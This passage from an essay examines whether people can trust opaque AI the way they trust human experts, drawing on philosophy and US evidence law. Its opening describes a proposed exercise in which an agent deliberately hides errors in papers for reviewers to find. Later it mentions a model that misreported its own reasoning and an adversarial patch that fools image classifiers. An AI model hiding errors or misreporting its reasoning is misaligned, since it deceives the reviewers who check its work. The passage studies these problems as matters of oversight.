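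These points make the Institute's conclusion less certain, though they don't remove the difficulty. A company learns from customers when its product fails, while a mistaken safety assessment may give no sign of trouble until it is too late. Experimental results also need interpreting before they can support an overall assessment, and the Institute expects many of the errors to occur at that stage. However, the claim that agents will make more undetectable errors than people is a prediction. The paper gives plausible reasons for it but no measured comparison.

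The Institute suggests ways to gather such evidence. Agents could work on research problems whose solutions appeared after the agents' training data ended, and researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. In another proposed exercise, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. This would show which deliberate errors reviewers miss, but it would be weaker evidence about accidental ones, because an agent told to hide an error has to know that it is an error.

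## How laypeople trust human experts, and whether machines are similar

Most people could not find an error in a scientific paper, whether an AI agent hid it or a human author made it by accident. They still believe much of what scientists report, and this seems reasonable. If people can trust human experts without following their reasoning, perhaps they can trust machines the same way.

### Believing without the evidence

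Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can rationally believe things for which they have no evidence of their own, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. He believed, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer, although he had never examined the studies.

Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat comes from premature contractions. The patient hasn't done the tests, lacks the training to do them, can't judge the results and may not understand them. But she has reason to think the cardiologist has made the long and systematic inquiry that would produce the evidence. Hardwig considers this enough to make her belief rational. If it weren't, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each could examine a smaller share of the evidence.

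Hardwig also argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. The patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can judge whether it is sound. She may reasonably refuse to defer if she finds that the cardiologist has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting a colleague. These reasons matter more for her than for other cardiologists, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. She can also ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but then she relies on them too.

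According to Hardwig, the cardiologist's word gives the patient a reason to believe the diagnosis but no evidence that it is true. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* accepts that we depend on experts but rejects this claim. Almassi seems to be right. If the cardiologist's diagnoses are usually correct, hearing one makes it more likely that the patient has the condition, which is what evidence ordinarily does. Hardwig is right that the diagnosis adds little to the test results, since another cardiologist who had studied them would learn almost nothing more from hearing it.

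### Two doctors who disagree

When experts disagree and it's unclear who is better, Hardwig thinks a layperson must either suspend judgement or choose on some non-rational basis. Goldman (2001) is more hopeful, and in *Experts* he lists five kinds of evidence that might help her choose.

Suppose a 60-year-old woman has a painful knee. Dr Adams says an operation on her torn cartilage would reduce the pain more than exercise would, and Dr Baker says it wouldn't.

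| Source of evidence | What the patient learns | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Adams points to a tear on the scan. Baker replies that many people of her age have a tear and no pain. | Content, if she can assess the arguments |
| Agreement from other experts | Three more doctors side with Adams. | Content, if they examined the knee themselves |
| Appraisals by other experts | A medical board has certified both doctors, and colleagues rate Adams more highly. | Method (their training) and record |
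| Interests and biases | Adams earns a fee for each operation. Baker owns part of an exercise clinic. | Method (what may have swayed their judgement) |
| Past record | Of Adams's last 200 patients, 140 had less pain a year after the operation. | Record |

The patient can't just add up this evidence. Adams's record gives no reason to prefer the operation if 140 of 200 similar patients would have improved with exercise. Both doctors would profit from the treatments they recommend. The certificates show that each doctor satisfied a board, but Goldman points out that such boards certify people who share their methods and basic beliefs. A school of astrology could issue certificates too, so a certificate is only as reliable as the field that grants it.

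The patient can use only part of the doctors' arguments, even though these seem to be the most direct evidence. If Adams says that the pain began after a fall, the patient knows whether it did. Goldman calls such statements exoteric. The claim that a tear of this kind causes pain is esoteric, meaning that she can't assess it from her own knowledge. She would also struggle to judge how strongly the doctors' evidence supports their conclusions.

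She could instead treat the discussion as a test of the doctors. If Baker answers every point Adams makes, while Adams leaves Baker's unanswered, Baker may know more about knees. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification and considers it a legitimate but inconclusive reason to prefer Baker. Its weakness is that the patient can notice a reply without being able to tell whether it was any good.

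Goldman trusts quick and smooth answers even less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more than their opponents. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people can earn a lot of money by seeming confident. Fluent argument is even weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a language model. A person usually has to know some medicine to discuss it fluently for an hour, but a language model writes fluently about almost any subject, even when it is wrong.

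The patient may do best to have a third doctor examine the knee without knowing what the first two concluded. Someone qualified would then have checked the answer, even though the patient had not. None of Goldman's five sources requires the patient to know how Adams reached her opinion.

### Ross's blueprint for opaque machines

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that the way we defer to experts can serve as a blueprint for using opaque AI. A patient would need something like a medical education to understand all of her doctor's reasoning, so to her the doctor is a black box. She trusts the doctor because boards and hospitals check that doctors are competent and can take away their licences. Ross thinks people want transparency in AI mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If institutions could establish that trustworthiness in another way, people might reasonably use the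 system without understanding it.

Refusing to use opaque systems also carries risks. If an opaque program predicts floods better than any readable one, people who insist on the readable one may drown in a flood that the opaque one would have predicted.

Ross does not conclude that any accurate black box will do. She adapts Hardwig's account into three conditions for using an opaque system where people could come to harm:

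- Neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale required.
- No transparent model could practically perform it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time available.

She accepts that these conditions would exclude many systems already in use. If Rudin is right that a short list of rules predicts arrests as well as COMPAS, COMPAS fails the condition about transparent models.

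The conditions also show a difference between human experts and machines. The patient can't assess her cardiologist's reasons, but other cardiologists can, and those who certify doctors rely on this. When Ross applies the idea to AI, even specialists can't follow the reasoning. An institution that certifies an opaque program therefore has to rely much more on the program's answers in tests. It can still inspect the training data and the developers' procedures, but it can't question the program about a difficult case and judge its reasons as an examiner judges a medical student's.

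Ross recognises that certification for human experts earned its reputation over a long history, which AI lacks. She tentatively suggests measuring a system's experience in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead of years. This is a poor substitute, because a medical board learns over the years from patients who recovered or died, whereas another pass through the same data supplies no new outcomes. Her more promising proposal is to build several systems with different designs and training data and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

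### Do experts know their own reasons?

A defender of the analogy can reply that experts are less transparent to one another than they seem, because people often don't know why they reached a judgement. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

In one experiment, researchers asked people in a shop which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of people chose the pair furthest to the right and only 12% the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have influenced them, almost everyone denied it. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it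 because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders, who had only read descriptions of such situations, to guess what would influence people. The guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour often infer them from general ideas about what is plausible instead of observing them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is similar, since it described the usual method instead of the one the model used.

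Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants in these experiments often lacked the information they needed to explain their answers. A student who memorised "ocean" and "moon" could not know what she would have answered otherwise, and the researchers knew only because they could compare groups. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thinking much more accurately if they think aloud while they work, because they tend to guess when asked afterwards.

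In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks offered another reading of the stocking experiment. The shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected their choices only through these comparisons, so the shoppers would have been partly right to deny that position was their reason.

The experiments therefore show that people can be wrong about their own reasons, but not that they usually are. Reading a scan also differs from choosing between identical stockings, because radiologists learn to look for particular signs and can point to them. If doctors do misreport their reasons, we should be cautious about doctors, but that wouldn't make a false explanation of a machine's judgement any more useful.

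### A double standard

John Zerilli and his co-authors argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many proposed rules demand more transparency from machines than people have to provide, and more than is necessary. A defendant who is refused bail can expect the judge to state her reasons, but not to describe what happened in her brain. On their view, a machine should only have to give the same kind of explanation. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard exists but is appropriate in some situations.

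One argument for asking more of machines is that the reasons people give can influence their later decisions. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, grants that people can bring their future thinking and behaviour into line with their explanations, and that current explanation programs can't. For example, a judge might say that she refused bail because the defendant had missed two hearings, when in fact she was just tired. Lawyers will expect her to apply the same rule to the next defendant who has missed two hearings, and she has a reason to do so. Her explanation could then describe her later decisions accurately even though it was false about the first. A program such as LIME doesn't have this effect, because its explanation leaves the system that made the decision unchanged.

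Peters responds that developers can monitor a machine and adjust it when its behaviour doesn't fit its explanations, as the judge does for herself. They would have to look for such mismatches, but they could do so without knowing the right answers. For instance, they could ask a language model for its criteria, give it 100 new cases and count how often its decisions follow those criteria. A high count would show that the stated criteria predict the model's behaviour, but not that they are good criteria. The same limit applies to judges, who can consistently apply a bad rule.

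The dispute mixes questions about fairness with questions about truth. A defendant may be entitled to reasons from whoever decides his case, even if a decision without reasons would be equally accurate. When the only question is whether an answer is true, there's no obvious reason to judge humans and machines by different standards, because the answer needs enough evidence whoever gives it. But people usually know more about human experts already, so they may need more information about a machine to reach the same confidence, just as an employer asks more questions about a stranger than about a former colleague.

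### Where the comparison breaks down

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, as scientists reason with models, while keeping track of the similarities and differences. One difference is that present AI systems probably lack the intention to communicate, which philosophers usually consider necessary for testimony. This may hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether a scan shows a tumour, but four other differences could matter more.

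A patient and her doctor share a human psychology, so the patient has some idea of when the doctor might go wrong. She knows that people make mistakes when they are tired, rushed or proud. Machines can fail in ways that this knowledge doesn't cover. In 2018, Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers report a toaster in almost any picture that contained it. A doctor would not normally make this mistake, so a person who relies on her sense of human error would not know when to doubt the classifier.

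Shared psychology can also conceal errors. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If a patient and her doctor both give too much weight to a dramatic recent case, neither is likely to notice the mistake. Mizrahi had earlier argued that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. If that holds in some field, people should not have trusted the experts there, so the analogy between experts and machines gives them no reason to trust machines in that field.

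Experts also have reputations and can face lawsuits. A doctor who makes careless diagnoses may lose patients, money and eventually her licence, so she has reasons to be careful with each one. A program has nothing to lose. The company that sells it does, and a large company may be easier to sue than a single doctor, but the threat of a lawsuit affects the company when it designs and tests the program, not when the program reads a particular scan. In either case, the threat works well only if errors are discovered. A demographer who forecasts a city's population in 2046 may have retired by then, so she, like the machine, has little to lose by being wrong.

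A third difference is independence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Having a thousand followers doesn't make his claims any more credible, because they would agree with him whether or not he was right.

In the knee example, suppose the patient thinks it 70% likely that Adams is right, which is odds of 7 to 3. She then consults Dr Chen, who examines the knee herself. If Chen would agree with Adams 80% of the time when Adams is right and 30% of the time when Adams is wrong, her agreement changes the odds to

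7/3 × 80/30 ≈ 6.2

or a probability of about 86%. But if Chen is a devoted former student who would agree 95% of the time in either case, the ratio is 95/95 and the probability stays at 70%.

Copies of one AI system are more like the followers, because they all share any mistake learned in training. Doctors also share textbooks and teachers, so this is a difference of degree. In 2022, Ross could not say whether there were enough separately designed systems to consult. Users can now ask systems from several companies the same question, though these systems may have learned from much the same data.

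### Answering for a result

The remaining difference is responsibility. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved a particular kind of particle. Each author was a layperson about much of the work, and many would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

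Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the common view that scientists who depend on each other's work need trust and not just reliance. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurements trusts her not to fake them or do careless work, and can hold her responsible if she does. Using instruments also involves trusting people. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers and builders, who can answer for how it works. A scientist can use a device she doesn't understand if she trusts someone who does.

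Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this chain, because not even its developers fully understand how it reaches its results. This matters most when the results depend on values. Suppose researchers want to count hateful messages. Which messages they should count depends partly on whether it is worse to miss abuse or to condemn a harmless joke. A person sorting the messages could explain her criteria, but a neural network may apply criteria that nobody chose or can describe. Koskinen thinks that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use such systems, but leaves out who can answer for the results.

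Peters replies that Koskinen expects too much. He thinks responsibility for a system requires only the ability to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably, not a full understanding of it. Parents don't fully understand why a three-year-old acts as he does, but they are responsible for the damage he causes. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so Koskinen's condition would imply that nobody can trust any scientist. Peters also worries that her view would let companies use a product's opacity as an excuse to deny responsibility for it.

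His example of the child doesn't fully support his argument. Parents have to pay for windows their three-year-old breaks, but that gives nobody a reason to believe the child when he says it will rain tomorrow. Someone can be liable for a system without being able to vouch for what it reports. Koskinen similarly wrote in her 2024 response that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool whose results they can't take informed responsibility for. She added that scientists can publicly provide everything their colleagues need to evaluate a conclusion.

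Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, asks what this "everything" includes. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the amyloid plaques (protein deposits) and adds that she trained on thousands of scans and has been highly accurate. These seem like strong reasons, although they don't reveal everything that happened in her mind. Peters argues that similar reasons could in principle support an opaque program's diagnosis. An explanation tool could highlight the plaques, and the developers could report the program's training and accuracy. They could also cover the highlighted area and see whether the program's performance drops, which would suggest that the area mattered. Some uncertainty would remain, but Peters thinks that trust comes in degrees and that human science is never free of uncertainty.

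This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete transparency from machines. But the neuroradiologist's reasons are persuasive largely because other people can check them. Colleagues can look at the plaques themselves, and her accuracy was established on patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. Without visible plaques or confirmed diagnoses, a patient would have only her training to go on and much less reason to believe her.

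The city council would face this problem with a human demographer too. She could explain her assumptions, sign the forecast and defend it at a public meeting, which the machine's owner might be unable to do. Other demographers could find mistakes in her reasoning. But if neither she nor they have a record of accurate twenty-year forecasts, her willingness to take responsibility for the forecast doesn't show that it is right, and the council should be cautious about her forecast as well as the machine's.

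## How courts judge experts and machines by their methods

Jurors often have to decide questions they could not answer on their own, such as whether a drug caused a birth defect, after hearing experts contradict each other. In United States federal courts, the judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear her opinion, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. The judge therefore has to assess the method without deciding whether the answer is right.

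### From Daubert to Rule 702

The Supreme Court set out this approach in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the earlier data. The lower courts refused to admit their evidence under a 1923 rule that required a technique to be generally accepted in its field.

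The Supreme Court held that this rule no longer applied and suggested that judges consider several factors:

- whether scientists can test the theory or technique, and whether they have
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether any standards control its use
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

The Court told judges to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". Yet judges can apply much of the list without looking at how the method works. An error rate is a track record. Peer review and general acceptance show what other experts think, which is one of Goldman's five sources of evidence. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become amateur scientists. He wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status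 to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some judges wouldn't either.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court accepted that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another". Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer after working with fluid contaminated by chemicals called PCBs. His experts blamed the PCBs, partly because infant mice injected with massive doses had developed tumours. Joiner was an adult, his exposure had been far smaller, and the mice had a different kind of tumour. The experts also cited four studies of people, but none clearly linked PCBs to lung cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

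Justice Stevens disagreed with that part of the ruling. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, and he did not think this was inherently unscientific. His objection shows how hard it is to separate an expert's method from the conclusion. If weighing all the evidence counts as a method, a judge can hardly tell whether an expert used it well without weighing the evidence herself.

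An invented example shows how a sound method can leave such a gap. Suppose a careful study follows 100,000 workers exposed to a chemical and 100,000 similar workers who were not exposed. A certain cancer develops in 300 of the exposed workers and 200 of the others. An expert then testifies that the chemical probably caused one exposed worker's cancer. But about 200 of the 300 exposed workers would have developed the cancer anyway, so if nothing else distinguishes this worker, the probability that the chemical caused his cancer is

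(300 − 200) ÷ 300 ≈ 33%

A civil court usually requires more than 50%, which would take more than 400 cases among the exposed workers. The calculation assumes that the chemical only adds cases and doesn't make the other 200 occur earlier. In 1995, when *Daubert* had returned to the lower courts, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit used similar arithmetic. It asked for evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and excluded the families' experts again.

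A judge can find this gap only by comparing the expert's conclusion with her data. This checks the answer only in part, because it can show that the data don't support the conclusion but not that the conclusion is false.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now reflects both decisions. The side that offers an expert must show it is more likely than not that her knowledge will help the jury, that her testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that her methods are reliable, and that her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule has stated this standard explicitly since 2023 because many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury. Experts on opposite sides can both satisfy the rule, so a judge who admits an opinion has not found that it is probably true.

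The last three requirements match three of the four premises that connect a visible method to a right answer. Rule 702 doesn't separately require proof of the other premise, that the expert used the method she describes. The opposing lawyers have to test that through cross-examination and through discovery, the exchange of documents and information before trial.

### Whether judges and jurors can assess a method

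Rehnquist's suspicion about judges turned out to be well founded. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges, about nine in ten of whom supported the role that *Daubert* describes. The researchers asked how the judges would apply each factor and counted how many showed a clear understanding of it:

| Factor | Judges who clearly understood it |
|---|---|
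| Falsifiability (whether a test could prove the theory wrong) | 5% |
| Error rate | 4% |
| Peer review | 71% |
| General acceptance | 82% |

The judges did well on the two factors that let them rely on other scientists' opinions, but badly on the two that would help them assess a method or its record for themselves. These were survey answers, however, and a judge with briefs from both sides might do better.

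In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether judges would notice a flawed experiment. They gave 144 Florida judges a summary of a sexual-harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about an experiment. In some versions the experiment was sound. In others it lacked a control group, had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or used an experimenter who knew what result to expect. The researchers also varied whether the experiment had passed peer review. Neither the flaws nor the peer review significantly affected whether the judges would admit the evidence.

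Jurors did only slightly better. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written case about child sexual abuse. In the case, a defence expert described his own study of how suggestion affects witnesses' memories. The study was either sound or had one of the same three flaws. Participants rated the sound study higher than the one with no control group, but not higher than the ones with a confound or experimenter bias.

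In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination and contrary evidence to expose weak testimony that a judge had admitted. *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested one form of contrary evidence. Participants read a written trial, and in some versions an opposing expert criticised the first expert's methods. Those who read the criticism were more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling a sound study from a flawed one.

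If a judge admits sound and flawed studies equally often, her decision to admit one is no evidence that it is sound. These experiments don't show that this is true of all judges or all flaws. They used short written cases about psychology, participants did not deliberate as a jury would, and a real judge can appoint her own expert. But they are among the few direct tests of whether people without specialist training can spot a bad method from a description, and most participants could not.

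### Error rates and source code

Courts face a similar choice with forensic evidence. They can ask how often an examiner or a program gets the right answer, or ask to see the method used.

President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology favoured the first approach in its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It reviewed methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or the marks a gun leaves on ammunition. Because examiners rely partly on subjective judgement, the council treated these methods as black boxes. To test such a method, researchers give many examiners samples whose true source is known and count the errors, without asking how each examiner decided.

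The council found only one well-designed study of this kind on firearms. In that study, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases, including 2,178 comparisons in which the cases came from different guns. The examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 comparisons, wrongly reported a match in 22 and called 735 inconclusive. The error rate depends heavily on what one does with the inconclusive answers:

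| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out (22 ÷ 1,443) | 1.5% |
| Count them as acceptable (22 ÷ 2,178) | 1.0% |
| Count them as errors (757 ÷ 2,178) | 34.8% |

The council left them out and reported a rate of one false match per 66 conclusive comparisons, and said the true rate could be as high as one in 46. It concluded that one study was not enough to establish the method's validity. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the average is a poor guide to how often the particular examiner who testifies makes mistakes. The examiners also knew they were in a study and may have been more careful than usual.

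Corey Pickett, a defendant in New Jersey, took the second approach. Prosecutors had charged him with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. They relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. It linked Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. The program's maker pointed to its validation studies and offered only restricted access to the source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered the code disclosed to the defence, with protection for the company's trade secrets.

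Reading code has revealed problems in two similar programs. The developers of STRmix found a coding mistake that had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia. In 2016 a defence expert read the code of a program built by New York City's forensic laboratory and found a function that discarded data from some samples. The laboratory's published descriptions of the program did not mention this function.

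An error-rate study can easily miss a rare fault. If a coding mistake affects one sample in 1,000, a study of 300 samples has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of including no affected sample. Someone reading the code might find the mistake even if no test had triggered it. But TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and at ten lines an hour, a figure that came up in the *Pickett* litigation, reading them would take 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

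Code with no errors can still apply a statistical model that doesn't suit the sample. The advisers' report accepted DNA programs of this kind only for mixtures of up to three people in which each person supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Researchers had not yet shown how accurate the programs were beyond that range, and they could not have found out by reading the code. Reading source code would also reveal less about a neural network, because nobody writes its weights by hand.

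### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts, which leaves a gap when someone without expertise reports what a machine concluded. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

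In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to the same opinion from a witness. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the evidence rules committee had voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

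Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, reported 59 written comments on the rule by the deadline. Only 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts already routinely admit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised the opposite worry, that the rule would encourage people to offer unreliable evidence. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) before a January hearing criticised the plan to apply standards written for human experts to models and algorithms.

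Lawyers also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice said at the committee's May 2026 meeting that the problem had not yet arisen in court and that it would rather have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that only copies the contents of a phone from one that analyses them, for instance to infer who knows whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could currently admit results from the second kind of program through a witness with no expertise, without applying Rule 702.

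The committee's revised draft of the rule refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence". It requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. But the side offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show that it has a low error rate. The draft would therefore accept a track record and information about training in place of an explanation of how the system reached a particular answer, which is close to Durán's position. The note also tells judges to consider whether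 the training data represent the relevant population, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

Even an accurate tool could have difficulty meeting these requirements. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that many of the best tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to reveal the training data, error rates and validation studies a court would want to see. Nobody can cross-examine a machine, so the draft note also suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

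On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study the revised draft further rather than publish it for another round of comments. The committee above it, which oversees all the federal rules of procedure, took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The evidence committee heard from expert panels in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. They also discussed a separate proposal on deepfakes, which raise the question of whether a recording is genuine, and the committee appeared split. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Without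 Rule 707, judges can still exclude unreliable machine evidence, but they have no rule written for that purpose.

### An expert's AI prompts

Courts have also had to decide how much human experts must disclose about their use of AI. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell and related companies over a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert on the history of climate science, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, had to work from a large collection of the companies' documents. According to Mondaq's *Magistrate Judge Orders Production Of AI Prompts Used By Expert Witness*, her side uploaded the documents to a private server and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter them into a smaller set.

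Shell asked for the prompts. The foundation replied that Oreskes had used only "search terms", which it had already handed over, and that an agreement between the two sides protected experts' notes. On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell. In passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026), he treated the way Oreskes had narrowed down the documents as part of her method. He found that the agreement didn't clearly cover prompts. He also had reason to doubt that the foundation had disclosed everything, because Oreskes's research assistant had referred to "prompts" in a sworn declaration.

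Farrish ordered the foundation either to disclose any further prompts and queries or to state formally, after a diligent search, that there were none. The foundation could face sanctions if that statement proved false. The order thus addresses whether an expert used the method she describes, a premise that Rule 702 leaves out. However, National Law Review's *The New Litigation Metadata* notes that the order covers prompts and queries but not everything the model wrote in reply.

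The foundation objected on 2 June, and the district court suspended the order until it had ruled on the objection. Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* described the legal precedent for the order as thin. District Judge Vernon Oliver nevertheless upheld the order on 20 November, according to Donovan's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), which was written with help from ChatGPT for a website devoted to Shell. His decision presumably ended the suspension. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), by the legal-technology company Minerva26, also reports that the district judge treated the prompts as part of the basis for Oreskes's opinions. It adds that nobody kept a complete record of the prompts, so Shell may never see the whole method.

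Even a complete record would show only what Oreskes's team asked for. A prompt for documents in which executives discuss the risks of climate change might reveal a one-sided search, but not which relevant documents GPT-4o missed. To check for missed documents, someone would have to read a sample of those it discarded. Suppose it discarded 500,000 and a reader found nothing relevant in 300 chosen at random. She could say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1% of the discarded documents, or 5,000, were relevant.

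Shell can also check the result without the prompts. The documents came from its own side, so its lawyers can search the full collection for anything that contradicts Oreskes and put it to her in cross-examination.
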